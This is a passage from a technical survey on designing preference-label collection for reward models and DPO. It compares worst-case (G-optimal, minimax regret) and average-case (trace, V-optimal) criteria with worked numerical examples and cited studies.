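All of this assumes that the designer sees the whole pool before choosing. If prompts arrive one by one in an arbitrary order, no method can bring the regret on the worst prompt to zero. Scheid and colleagues prove this with the earlier example in which only the last prompt shows the feature that matters.

In that example, θ is either (0,1) or (0,−1), and the last prompt has the responses (0,1) and (0,−1), so their rewards differ by 2. Each earlier vote is equally likely to go either way, because the responses differ only in a feature that doesn't affect the reward. Only the last vote is useful, and it is right 88% of the time. The best strategy is to follow it, which gives an expected regret of 2 × 12%, or 0.24.

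The result depends on three assumptions. If the designer knew the whole pool, half of the budget could go to the last prompt, and 500 votes with a gap of 2 would leave practically no doubt. If prompts arrived in random order and a tenth of them showed the second feature, about a tenth of the labels would cover it. If regret were averaged over the prompts instead of maximized, the failure would add only 0.24/T to the average, because it affects one prompt out of T.

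So the theorem is mainly a reason to collect the pool before spending the labelling budget, and less a limit on what annotators can teach. Developers who select prompts in advance are in the easier setting, while those who label user traffic as it comes in are closer to the hard one. Real traffic, though, is rarely arranged to defeat the design.

### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often see more than two answers to a prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues study how to choose which lists to send to annotators from a pool of L lists, each with a prompt and K answers. In one version, annotators give every answer a noisy score. In the other, they rank all K answers according to the Plackett-Luce model. Under this model, the annotator picks the best answer with probabilities proportional to e^reward, then picks the best of those left in the same way until all are ranked. With two answers,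 this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Their method, Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation), describes each list by a matrix A instead of a single vector. For scores, the columns of A are the features of the answers. For rankings, they are the difference vectors of all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The design gives each list a share π(A), and the information matrix becomes

V(π) = Σ π(A) A Aᵀ

The variance factor of a list is trace(Aᵀ V⁻¹ A), the sum of the variance factors of the columns of A. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that every part of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem holds for lists as well as pairs, including the minimum of d and the limit of d(d+1)/2. Their proof is nearly the same as the one for pairs.

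For example, a question might have three answers at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The difference vectors are then (1,0), (0,1) and (1,−1). The list's variance factor is 2, as it must be for two features, and each pair contributes 2/3 to it. If annotators compared one pair at a time, with the comparisons split equally among the pairs, each pair would have a variance factor of 2.

This somewhat overstates the value of a ranking by treating it as three separate comparisons, since the three results in a ranking cannot contradict each other. When all three rewards are equal, a Plackett-Luce ranking carries 7/9 of the information of three independent comparisons, which is still more than two would carry.

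### The error bound for Dope

Dope's main result bounds the prediction error of the worst list, which is the sum of the squared errors of the list's columns. For scores, this sum is at most of order d²/n after n lists, with high probability. Its square root is therefore at most of order d/√n, the same rate as for ODPO.

Scores give much better constants because they avoid the problem of uninformative votes. With 16 features, a million lists and noise of standard deviation at most one, the proof bounds the sum of squared errors by 0.0045 with 95% probability. The plug-in rule then has a regret of at most 0.095 on every list.

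For rankings, the bound is of order K⁶d²/n, so ranking seven answers instead of two makes the guarantee about 1,800 times weaker, even though each ranking carries more information. Part of the increase comes from adding up errors over more pairs. The rest comes from an estimate by Zhu and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues say this estimate may not be tight in K, and in their simulations longer lists made the problem easier.

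The bound is also loose when each list has two answers. To remove the unknown θ, the proof replaces the information factor with a lower bound of about 0.009, although the factor's smallest possible value in the unit ball is 0.105. This doesn't affect the design, because the constant is the same for every list.

Uniform sampling has no such guarantee, as the earlier example with a single informative prompt showed. In the paper's version, each of the L lists has two answers, and the second is always (0,0,1). The first answer is (1,0,0) in every list but one, where it is (0,1,0). Under uniform sampling with scores, that list has a variance factor of L + 1. The optimal design reduces the largest variance factor to 3 by giving half of the labels to that list and the other half to any of the others. With 2,000 lists, uniform sampling needs 667 times as many labels as the optimal design to reach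 the same accuracy on the worst list.

If the rewards stay fixed as the budget grows, errors in ordering answers vanish much faster than these rates. When the labels are scores, the probability of misordering two answers with a gap Δ is at most 2 exp(−Δ²n/(4d)). With a gap of 0.2 and 16 features, this bound is 0.4% after 10,000 lists. The slower d/√n rate applies in the worst case, when answers are nearly tied.

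Mukherjee and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound. They believe Dope is nearly optimal for prediction error but acknowledge that it may not be optimal for ranking.

### What later methods improve

Thekumparampil and colleagues used the same kind of design for rankings in their earlier method for selecting groups of answers. Han and colleagues derive matching upper and lower bounds under an average-case criterion for a language model trained directly on the comparisons. Both work in the offline setting.

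Methods that see each vote before choosing the next pair can reduce the effect of κ further. Several earlier regret bounds for such methods with linear rewards contain κ as a factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues move it to a term that matters less as the number of rounds grows. Their algorithm keeps all reward functions that explain the past votes nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It selects the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between their rewards. As it learns, it increasingly compares good responses with each other, and these comparisons are close to ties, where a vote carries the most information.

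This result concerns cumulative regret, so it does not directly improve on ODPO. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) studies simple regret, but with yes-or-no ratings of single options instead of comparisons. It measures regret as the lost probability of a positive rating and shows that the best possible rate is d/√(κ\*T), where κ\* is the inverse of the information factor at the best option. Its adaptive algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic terms.

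A larger κ\* seems to help here only because probabilities hardly differ when nearly every rating is positive. Converted into reward, the regret rate is d√(κ\*/T), which increases with κ\*. If the best option gets positive ratings 99.75% of the time, κ\* is about 405 and this regret is about ten times what it would be at 50%. If the ODPO argument were extended to gaps of 6, the regret would be about 40 times that for gaps of at most 2.

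Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues also found that adding some poor options can speed up learning considerably if those options have less predictable ratings. Their algorithms kept sampling these options, while methods built for cumulative regret avoided them.

An offline design can get some of the same protection by spreading its labels more widely. In the example with three pairs, giving each a third of the budget raises the largest variance factor from 2 to 2.4, but it lowers the variance of the hidden tie at θ = (6, −6) from 584/n to 12/n without requiring a guess about θ. This becomes impractical with 100,000 pairs, because a developer cannot give each one a useful number of labels. The surest way to find the near-ties is then to label one batch and use the votes to choose the next.

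## Can maximal regret be minimised directly?

Maximal regret is easy to compute after the labels have been collected, provided that the reward parameters that are still possible form a set with a simple shape and the responses can be listed. Choosing comparisons in advance to minimise it is much harder. Researchers have solved this only for short questionnaires and for problems with special structure.

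Let C be the set of reward parameters that are still possible. The maximal regret of choosing response a is

MR(a) = max over alternatives a′ of [ max over θ in C of θᵀ(a′ − a) ]

The earlier definition averaged over random labels before taking the maximum. Here C already reflects the labels, so there is no randomness left to average over. Choosing the response with the smallest MR applies Savage's minimax regret criterion to the remaining uncertainty.

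### Three responses and one unknown number

Suppose a prompt has the responses a = (1,0), b = (0,1) and c = (0.45,0.45). We know only that θ = (t, 1 − t) for some t between 0 and 1. The rewards are t for a, 1 − t for b and 0.45 for c.

If we choose a and t turns out to be 0, our regret is 1. The same is true of b if t is 1. With c, our regret is at most 0.55, so c minimises maximal regret. But if we average uniformly over t, a and b are better than c, because they each earn 0.5 on average and c earns 0.45.

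Response c is never the best, because the better of a and b always earns at least 0.5. Tossing a coin between a and b earns 0.5 on average whatever t is, which lowers the maximal expected regret to 0.5. Minimax regret therefore selects c only if the choice is restricted to a single response.

### One small problem per alternative

The formula for MR contains two maxima, and their order doesn't matter, so we can take the alternatives one at a time and find the worst θ for each.

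If linear constraints define C, finding the worst θ is a linear programme that maximises θᵀ(a′ − a) under those constraints. For a prompt with 16 responses, evaluating one response requires solving 15 linear programmes, and evaluating all of them requires 240.

If C is a confidence ellipsoid, there is a closed form. Suppose T labels with Gaussian noise give the estimate θ̂, and C contains every θ with T(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V(π) (θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where β sets the confidence level. With b = a′ − a, the largest possible advantage of the alternative is

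θ̂ᵀb + β √(bᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b / T)

The largest gap over θ in C is the estimated gap plus a multiple of the square root of the variance factor. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no θ in C gives a larger gap, and the gap reaches this value at the edge of the ellipsoid in the direction V⁻¹b from θ̂.

The same three responses can be compared with no restriction on θ, using labels that have noise of standard deviation one and are split evenly between the directions (1,0) and (0,1). If the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), then a and b tie for first and c is 0.05 behind. The variance factor is 4 for a against b and only 1.01 for c against either. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence (β = 2.45), the maximal regret is 0.155 for a or b and 0.128 for c, so c is still the minimax choice. With more than about 2,400 labels, a and b have lower maximal regret than c.

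The closed form for maximal regret depends on θ̂, which a designer can't compute before collecting the labels. But under the plug-in rule the estimated gap is never positive, so the designer can limit maximal regret in advance by minimising the largest variance factor, as a G-optimal design does.

*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) describes a method that alternates between the two steps. Each phase draws samples according to a G-optimal design for the remaining options, then drops every option whose estimate is too far below the best one. The next phase doubles the precision. The samples within each phase are chosen in advance, but the choice depends on the results of earlier phases.

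### Which comparison reduces regret most?

Suppose a person answers one question about the three responses without error. Each answer adds a linear constraint on θ:

| Question | Answer | Remaining values of t | Minimax choice | Its maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b? | a | 0.5 or more | a | 0 |
| a or b? | b | 0.5 or less | b | 0 |
| a or c? | a | 0.45 or more | a | 0.1 |
| a or c? | c | 0.45 or less | b | 0 |

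Comparing a with b settles the choice, although t could still be anywhere in half of its range. Comparing a with c guarantees only 0.1. The best question leaves out the current minimax choice and does not estimate θ precisely.

This way of choosing questions comes from decision support, where software recommends something to one user after a short interview. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier tried to reduce minimax regret in as few questions as possible by asking the user to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

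Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, extended the approach to products with many configurable parts. There are too many configurations to list, so they compute minimax regret with integer programmes. Their most effective method generates constraints as it needs them. It finds the configuration with the lowest maximum regret over a few possible utility functions, searches for the utility function and alternative that give this configuration the highest regret, adds them as a constraint and repeats.

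Of the strategies compared for choosing questions, "halve largest gap" has the strongest theoretical guarantee. It reduces uncertainty evenly over the whole utility function. "Current solution" asks only about parts of the utility function that affect the current recommendation or its strongest rival. It has weaker guarantees but worked much better in practice, because many preferences make no difference to the final choice. With all of these strategies, the next question can't be chosen until the previous one has been answered.

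Annotators' votes are much noisier than these methods assume. In the example, the rewards of a and b differ by at most 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model at least 27% of votes favour the worse response. Turning one such vote into a constraint would often exclude the true θ. One remedy is to let each answer be wrong by a margin. With a margin of 0.1, the guarantee rises from 0 to 0.1 for comparing a with b, and from 0.1 to 0.3 for comparing a with c. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes another remedy, in which Bertsimas and O'Hair allow a limited number of past answers to be inconsistent. For crowdsourced votes, a confidence ellipsoid fitted to many labels seems safer than either remedy.

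### Maximum-regret questions for robots

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) applied the idea to robotics. A user sees two paths that a robot could take and picks one. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights. Regret here is the cost of the chosen path divided by the cost of the best path under the true weights.

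The algorithm draws a random sample of weight vectors and computes the best path for each. It then looks for two vectors whose best paths would each have high regret if the other vector were the true one. It multiplies the sum of the two regrets by the probability of each vector given the answers so far, so it ignores vectors that the user's answers have made implausible. The user compares the two paths, the algorithm updates the probabilities, and the process repeats. At the end, the robot takes the best path for the average weight vector, so the method uses a worst-case criterion only to choose the questions.

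Wilde and colleagues tested it with simulated users, who made more mistakes when two paths were similar. The rival method chose questions for the information they give about the weights, measured by entropy. There were three tasks, each with ten questions:

- In a driving task with four features, both methods found paths of about the same quality, although the entropy method estimated the weights more accurately.
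- In a driving task with more features, the regret method's mean and median errors were close to zero after eight questions. The entropy method's median error was still about 5% after ten.
- In a task with 19 features, where a mobile robot crosses areas that the user wants it to use or avoid, the regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. The entropy method's mean error was still about 15% after eight.

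In the last task, neither method estimated the weights well. The regret method did better because many different weights lead to the same best path, so distinguishing between them was unnecessary.

Its questions were also easier. In the first driving task, the simulated user gave the correct answer with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% for the entropy method. This is consistent with the earlier result that a vote carries the most information at a tie, because that result is about measuring the exact size of a gap near a known θ. When the gap is probably large and only its sign is unknown, a single answer can settle which option is better.

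The evidence comes only from simulated users, whose weights were drawn at random and sometimes made little sense, such as a preference for not following the road. The method also cannot choose all its questions in advance, because the probabilities used to choose each question depend on the previous answers.

### Fixing the questions in advance

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, do minimise maximal regret offline. Their motivating case is a housing agency in Los Angeles that has to choose a policy for allocating scarce homes to people experiencing homelessness. The problem for K questions has four layers:

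min over sets of K questions → max over answers → min over recommendations → max over θ consistent with the answers

The final quantity is the regret. In the second layer, the answers are as unhelpful as possible, whereas earlier sections averaged over them. In the three-response example with K = 1, solving this problem leads to comparing a with b.

Vayanos and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard. If the possible recommendations can be listed, the problem can be written as a linear programme in which some variables must be 0 or 1, but the size of the programme grows exponentially with the number of questions, K. Ten questions, a typical length for such surveys, have 1,024 possible sets of answers, while a thousand labels have about 10³⁰¹, so the method cannot plan a dataset for a reward model.

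They recommend choosing questions one at a time whenever possible, and reserve offline questions for settings without a computer or for comparing answers across people. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) likewise reports that adaptive questions lead to recommendations with higher worst-case utility. The difference can be large. If the only unknown is a number t, and questions can test whether t lies above any threshold, ten thresholds fixed in advance divide its range into 11 parts, whereas ten adaptive questions can narrow it down to one of 1,024 parts.

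### An exact solution for shops

Ahmadnejadsaein, Bennouna and El Housni (2026), in *The Value of Experiments in Assortment Optimization*, found an exact solution for noisy choices. In their problem, a retailer knows how much revenue each product brings in but not how much customers like it. Before deciding what to sell, the retailer can offer a trial selection to some customers and see what they buy. Customers choose according to the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options, including buying nothing. Maximal regret is the largest expected revenue loss over all possible preferences, so the average over choices is again taken before the maximum.

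Without a trial, leaving out a product risks losing its whole revenue, if it is the only one that customers want. Including a lower-revenue product risks losing the difference between its revenue and the highest revenue, if customers buy it instead of the highest-revenue product. The best selection balances these risks by including exactly the products whose revenue is more than half the highest.

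Even one customer can help a lot. Suppose one product brings in 1 and many others bring in about 0.5. The retailer first offers one customer only the first product. If the customer buys it, the retailer sells only that product from then on, and otherwise it sells everything. Let z be the probability that a customer buys the first product.

If z is below 0.5, selling everything could earn up to 0.5, but with probability z the retailer wrongly sells only the first product and earns z. The expected loss is z(0.5 − z), which is at most 1/16. If z is above 0.5, the opposite mistake has an expected loss of up to (1 − z)(z − 0.5), which is also at most 1/16. Without the trial, the maximal regret is 0.5.

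The table shows the smallest maximal regret, as a percentage of the highest revenue, for four patterns of revenue when the number of products is large. The last column is for the case where very many customers see the same trial selection.

| Revenues | No trial | One customer | Very many customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from zero to the highest | 50 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| One at the highest, the rest near half of it | 50 | 6.3 | 0 |
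| Half near the highest, half near a third of it | 33.3 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Half near the highest, half near an eighth of it | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

When revenues are evenly spaced, one customer provides almost all the benefit of a single trial, but in the last row one customer provides none. For any fixed list of at least three distinct revenues, the regret stays above zero no matter how many customers see the trial, because preferences can always be extreme enough to hide the relevant differences.

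More trial selections reduce maximal regret, and the retailer can choose all of them in advance. With d selections and many customers, the smallest maximal regret follows from placing all revenues and zero on a line and dividing them into at most d + 2 neighbouring groups so that the widest group is as narrow as possible. For evenly spaced revenues, this regret is 1/(d + 2) of the highest revenue. In general, reducing it to zero for n products takes n − 1 selections.

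The solution is a true offline design for maximal regret, but it relies on an ordering of the products that responses with hundreds of features don't have. Under the multinomial logit model, the best selection always consists of the most profitable products down to some cutoff, so the retailer only has to choose cutoffs.

### When the options change later

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object that low regret on one set of options does not guarantee low regret on another. They ask people to weigh six outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. The achievable outcomes change with donor supply and clinical practice, so the researchers want to learn each person's weights accurately enough to reuse them.

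In the three-response example, the maximal regret is 0 after a person prefers a to b, but we know only that t is at least 0.5. If someone adds the response (0.6, 0.8), choosing a can lose 0.2, and every other choice can lose more. By contrast, knowing t to within 0.01 would keep the regret of the plug-in rule below about 0.02 for any responses whose features lie between 0 and 1.

Zilberstein and colleagues also give a remedy. Suppose that θ has length one and that the options include every non-negative vector of length one. The best option is then θ itself, and choosing û instead has a regret of

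1 − ûᵀθ = ½ ‖û − θ‖²

Reducing the maximal regret to ε²/2 determines θ to within ε. For ε = 0.05, the regret target is 0.00125, which is far stricter than most single decisions require.

In simulations with six features, minimax regret adapted in this way reached the target precision with far fewer questions than random selection. The paper's own method, which first cuts down the set of possible weights and then eliminates candidate outcomes, needed fewer still. The test required every method to find θ, so reaching a good decision early did not count in minimax regret's favour. In a study with 26 people, the paper's method, which chooses each comparison based on the previous answers, needed about 40 comparisons per person on average.

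How well low regret in one scene carries over to others depends on the features. Wilde and colleagues tested this by moving the other car in their first driving task to five new starting positions. The error of a path in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with its error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance on other routes, because each weight concerns one area and one route may reveal little about the areas another crosses.

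## Which data does an average-case criterion choose?

An average-case criterion gives common prompts more labels than a G-optimal design does, but usually fewer than their share of the traffic. In the running example, it splits the budget 75/25 between the common and rare directions. With a smooth prior and enough labels, average regret is proportional to the variance factor, whereas worst-case regret is proportional to its square root. Minimising average regret therefore means minimising a weighted average of variance factors, which is the trace criterion.

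### Averaging regret over a prior

For two responses with a true gap of Δ, the plug-in rule has an expected regret of ΔΦ(−Δ/s), where s is the standard deviation of the estimated reward difference. The worst-case argument took the largest value of this, about 0.17 s. Now let the reward difference δ come from a prior with density f, where δ is positive if the first response is better and negative if the second is. The average regret is

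∫ f(δ) |δ| Φ(−|δ|/s) dδ

With many labels, s is small, and only values of δ within a few s of zero contribute to the integral. A smooth density hardly changes over such a narrow range, so we can replace f(δ) by its value at a tie, f(0). Substituting u = |δ|/s gives

average regret ≈ 2 f(0) s² ∫₀^∞ u Φ(−u) du = f(0) s² / 2

because the last integral equals 1/4. About half of this regret comes from gaps smaller than s, and 92% from gaps smaller than 2s. Near-ties therefore dominate the average just as they determine the worst case, but the average also takes into account how rare they are. A gap smaller than s has a probability of about 2 f(0) s and costs an amount of order s, so the product is of order s².

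For a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, there is an exact formula:

average regret = (τ/√(2π)) · (1 − 1/√(1 + s²/τ²))

The approximation f(0)s²/2 is within 1% of this when s is a tenth of τ, and about 18% too high when s is half of τ.

### The 75/25 split

The variance s² equals σ²/T times the variance factor, where T is the number of labels. If prompt x has difference vector b_x, frequency w_x and prior density f_x(0) at a tie, the design with the lowest average regret minimises

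Σ w_x f_x(0) b_xᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b_x = trace(V(π)⁻¹ M), where M = Σ w_x f_x(0) b_x b_xᵀ

If ties are equally likely on all prompts, the choice depends only on how frequent the prompts are. In the running example we then minimise 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), where p is the share of labels on common prompts. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = √(0.9/0.1) = 3, so p = 0.75.

In general, directions at right angles to each other get labels in proportion to the square roots of their weights. *Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) describes a similar "square root rule" for trials that compare several new treatments with one control. With nine new treatments, the control gets three times as many observations as each new treatment, because it appears in every comparison.

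The table uses 10,000 votes and a normal prior with standard deviation 0.4 on both gaps, so f(0) is almost exactly 1. Regrets are in thousandths.

| Split (common/rare) | Average regret, common prompts | Average regret, rare prompts | Average over all prompts | Worst-case regret, rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 10.7 |
| 75/25 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 50/50 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.8 |

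Moving from 50/50 to 75/25 lowers the average regret by 20%, as much as buying 25% more labels would. But on rare prompts, the average regret doubles and the worst-case regret rises by 41%. The 75/25 split has the lower overall average regret as long as rare prompts make up less than a quarter of the traffic.

Labelling pairs in proportion to their weights, as the 90/10 split does, always gives an average variance factor of d. Unlike the largest variance factor, the average can fall below d, and its minimum approaches 1 as the weights become very lopsided.

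### What the prior changes

The weights depend on the prior only through its density at a tie. If the gap on rare prompts has a standard deviation four times as large as on common ones, ties are a quarter as likely there, and the best split between common and rare prompts moves from 75/25 to 86/14. Rare prompts get fewer labels even though annotators now care more about the rare direction, because strong preferences take few labels to detect.

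The formula does not apply to the 99/1 prior in the earlier tables. That prior allowed only gaps of 0 and 0.2, so it had no near-ties in which a wrong choice would cause a loss.

With more than two responses, only ties for first place matter. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) measures the difficulty of a prior by the density, at zero, of the gap between the best option and the runner-up. Two options contribute most to this density if they have similar prior means and a realistic chance of being the best two. By the same reasoning, pairs of responses that are almost certainly poor matter little, although annotators may still have to compare them if they are informative about θ. A G-optimal design does not distinguish such pairs from likely contenders for first place. *Prior-Dependent Allocations for Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in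 Structured Bandits* (Nguyen, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) also fixes the allocation in advance from the prior and the structure of the problem, and proves error bounds for linear rewards.

### A-optimality and V-optimality

Statisticians often choose M without deriving it from regret. Setting M to the identity matrix gives an A-optimal design, which minimises the total variance of the coordinates of θ. Setting M to the average of b bᵀ over the prompts gives a V-optimal design, which minimises the average variance of the predicted reward differences. If ties are equally likely on all prompts, the V-optimal design also minimises average regret.

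In the running example, the A-optimal split is 50/50, but it depends on the features' units. Multiplying the second feature by 10 changes the A-optimal split to 91/9, while the V-optimal split stays at 75/25.

For votes, V-optimality has some support beyond the linear model with Gaussian noise. Chen and Biros bound the expected increase in log loss for classifiers trained by logistic regression, both above and below, by multiples of the V-optimal objective. Sharper known bounds use a ratio of information matrices that depends on the true parameter. This ratio equals the V-optimal objective when the parameter is zero, which for comparisons means that the two options in every pair are equally likely to win.

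Mussmann (2026) points out in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* that adaptive selection cannot improve either criterion in Bayesian linear regression, because the remaining variance depends on which labels we collect, not on their values. Adaptive selection can reduce regret, however, because after a first batch the developer can see which prompts are probably near-ties and use the remaining labels on those.

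As with G-optimal designs, finding the best shares is easy, but choosing whole labels optimally is NP-hard. Mussmann proves that greedy selection leaves at most (h + 1.58) times the smallest possible variance, where h is the largest prior variance of any candidate's outcome divided by the noise variance. Greedy selection can do badly when h is large. In a constructed case with h = 1,000, it leaves 200 times the optimal variance. A vague prior makes h large, so the guarantee is weakest for a developer who knows little about θ.

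### Three rates for the same regret

Researchers variously report that simple regret falls exponentially with the number of labels T, like 1/T, or like 1/√T. All three rates can hold for the same design. The table shows regrets, again in thousandths, for one pair with a variance factor of 2 and noise of standard deviation 1.

| Labels | Gap fixed at 0.2 | Average over a normal prior (standard deviation 0.4) | Least favourable gap |
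|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7 | 9.1 | 24.0 |
| 400 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| 1,600 | 0.0000015 | 0.62 | 6.0 |

As T grows, a fixed gap Δ becomes many times larger than the standard deviation s, and the chance of a mistake then falls roughly like exp(−Δ²/(2s²)), which is exponential in T. The least favourable gap shrinks along with s, so the chance of a mistake stays at 23% and only the loss from a mistake falls. Under a prior, the probability of a near-tie and the loss from a mistake in one both fall like 1/√T, so the expected loss falls like 1/T.

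A large pool of prompts can produce the 1/T rate even without a prior. For a fixed θ, the gaps θᵀb vary across prompts, and some will be close to zero. The density of these gaps near zero takes the place of f(0), and the regret averaged over prompts falls like 1/T until s is smaller than nearly all the gaps.

*Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) proves the 1/T rate for options with yes-or-no outcomes when the prior has a continuous density and doesn't change with T. The paper compares this with the known exponential rate for fixed parameters. For two options whose success rates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its bound is about 1/(3T), and f(0)s²/2 gives the same value if each option gets half of the samples.

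Their setting differs from offline design because the options share no features, so sampling one gives no information about another, and because the algorithm adapts. It first samples all options equally, discards those that are clearly worse than the best, and uses nearly all of the budget to sample the rest. In the cases that contribute most to the average regret, only two options remain. A fixed plan has to keep sampling all K options equally if the prior doesn't distinguish them. Its regret also falls at the 1/T rate, but is K/2 times as large, or eight times for 16 responses.

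Adaptive methods have less room to improve the worst-case rate. According to *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026), getting within ε of the best of d unrelated options takes on the order of d/ε² samples, and a fixed plan needs only a logarithmic factor more.

The probability of a mistake and the regret fall at different rates under a prior. Huang and colleagues show that the probability of recommending the wrong option falls no faster than 1/√T, because it counts every mistake equally, even one between two nearly equal options. If the learner may decline to answer in a small, fixed share of cases, it can decline when the leading options are too close to distinguish, and the probability of an undetected mistake then falls exponentially.

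### Optimal on average, poor on a particular case

*Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, 2022) shows that the sampling algorithm with the lowest possible Bayes regret can do poorly when the parameter is fixed. In a constructed example with three options, its regret falls no faster than some power of 1/T, while the regret of a method that eliminates options in stages falls exponentially.

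The cause is an unlucky start, in which the first few samples make the best option look bad and the Bayes-optimal algorithm stops sampling it too soon. The probability of such a start is a power of 1/T, which is too small to affect the average much, and the algorithm gains more by resolving near-ties among the options that still look good. For the fixed case, however, this probability is much larger than an exponentially small one.

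An offline design avoids this failure because early labels cannot affect how many labels an option gets later. The trace-optimal split still favours common prompts, but each direction's share of the labels stays fixed as the budget grows. For a fixed gap in the rare direction, regret falls exponentially under both 75/25 and 50/50, although the exponent under 75/25 is half as large. Komiyama likewise contrasts the result with inference from fixed samples, where Bayesian and frequentist methods agree in large samples.

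### A trace criterion for training on comparisons directly

So far the plug-in rule has chosen one response per prompt. Han and colleagues analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the language model itself to the comparisons. They measure the loss in the penalised objective, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. Their main theorem bounds this loss from both sides. For a design D and n comparisons, under several assumptions and for large enough n,

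loss ≤ (C/n) · tr(I(θ\*) Σ_D†(θ\*)) with probability at least 1 − δ

average loss ≥ (β/2n) · average of tr(I(θ\*) Σ_D†(θ\*))

Both averages in the lower bound are over a smooth prior on the true parameter θ\*, and the first is also over the labels. The bound holds for any way of estimating θ\* from the comparisons, not just DPO.

Σ_D measures how much information the labelled pairs give about θ. For linear features, it is β² V(π), the usual information matrix scaled by β². The dagger denotes an inverse restricted to the directions that comparisons can identify. I(θ\*) is the Fisher information matrix of the best language model under the penalised objective. For linear features, it is the covariance of the features of that model's responses, averaged over prompts. It is largest in the directions where errors in θ would change the model's behaviour most.

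Multiplying the two matrices and taking the trace again gives a weighted sum of variance factors. The weight of a pair is the frequency of its prompt times the best model's probabilities for the two responses. If that model is evenly split on every prompt in the running example, the best design is 75/25. If it chooses one response 99% of the time on common prompts but is evenly split on rare ones, the best design is 37/63. An average-case criterion can give most of the labels to rare prompts if the best model almost always chooses the same response on common ones.

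These weights are consistent with the earlier result for a smooth prior. For a prompt with two responses, let q be the best model's probability of giving the first. An error with variance s² in the estimated reward difference causes an expected loss of about q(1 − q)s²/(2β). If the initial model assigns both responses equal probability, averaging this loss over a prior that is wide compared with β again gives f(0)s²/2.

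The penalty does change the rates. Because the trained model shifts its probabilities gradually, a small error always causes some loss, even when the better response is obvious. Once s is small compared with β, the loss falls like 1/n for a fixed parameter, on average and in the worst case. The loss on a prompt is largest at an even split, where it is s²/(8β). A designer who takes the maximum over both θ and prompts therefore still minimises the largest variance factor, and the choice between 75/25 and 50/50 remains.

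### Designing at a reference parameter

Because θ\* is unknown, Han and colleagues compute the design at a reference parameter θ₀, such as the initial model's parameter. They prove that if θ₀ is close enough to θ\*, the trace under the resulting design is at most a constant factor times the smallest possible trace, and that this factor approaches 1 as θ₀ approaches θ\*.

A poor reference can lead to a much worse choice of data. Suppose that the initial model is evenly split on every prompt, but the best model would be 99% decided on common ones. Using the initial model as the reference leads to the 75/25 split, whose trace at θ\* is 1.75 times that of the 37/63 split. This kind of error is hard to rule out because training is meant to move the model away from θ₀.

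Han and colleagues call their bounds matching because both contain the same trace, but the constants differ greatly. For linear features, the upper bound's constant C is at least 16d/δ times the lower bound's β/2, which is a factor of about 246,000 for 768 features and 95% confidence. The bounds are still a good reason to minimise the trace, but they don't give a good estimate of how many labels a developer needs.

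The theorem also assumes that the responses to each prompt differ noticeably along every direction that any comparison in the pool can identify, which excludes many realistic pools. With 768 such directions, each prompt would need at least 769 responses. The running example violates the assumption too, because common prompts never show the second feature. For linear features, the proof seems to need only that the prompts cover every direction on average, so the trace criterion probably applies more widely than the theorem states.

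### Averaging over prompts but not over parameters

Zanette and colleagues use a mixed criterion that needs no prior over θ. For each prompt, it takes the largest standard deviation of any estimated reward, then averages these values over prompts.

The algorithm first runs a simulation on past prompts without rewards. For each prompt, a planner picks the response whose reward is most uncertain and updates the information matrix as if it had received a label. This produces a sequence of selection rules. During real data collection, the algorithm applies a randomly chosen rule from this sequence to each new prompt and never changes the rules in response to the labels. Ignoring logarithms, about d²/ε² labels are enough to bring the average regret below 2ε, and fewer are enough when there are few prompts and responses. The average regret therefore shrinks as 1/√T with the number of labels T,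 the same rate as in a worst-case guarantee. The simulation needs at most about d³/ε² past prompts, while an earlier method needs a number that grows like d¹⁶.

Applied to pairs in the running example, this criterion minimises 0.9/√p + 0.1/√(1 − p), which leads to the 81/19 split mentioned earlier.

| Split (common/rare) | Average variance factor | Average of its square root | Largest variance factor |
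|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 75/25 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| 81/19 | 1.64 | 1.23 | 5.3 |

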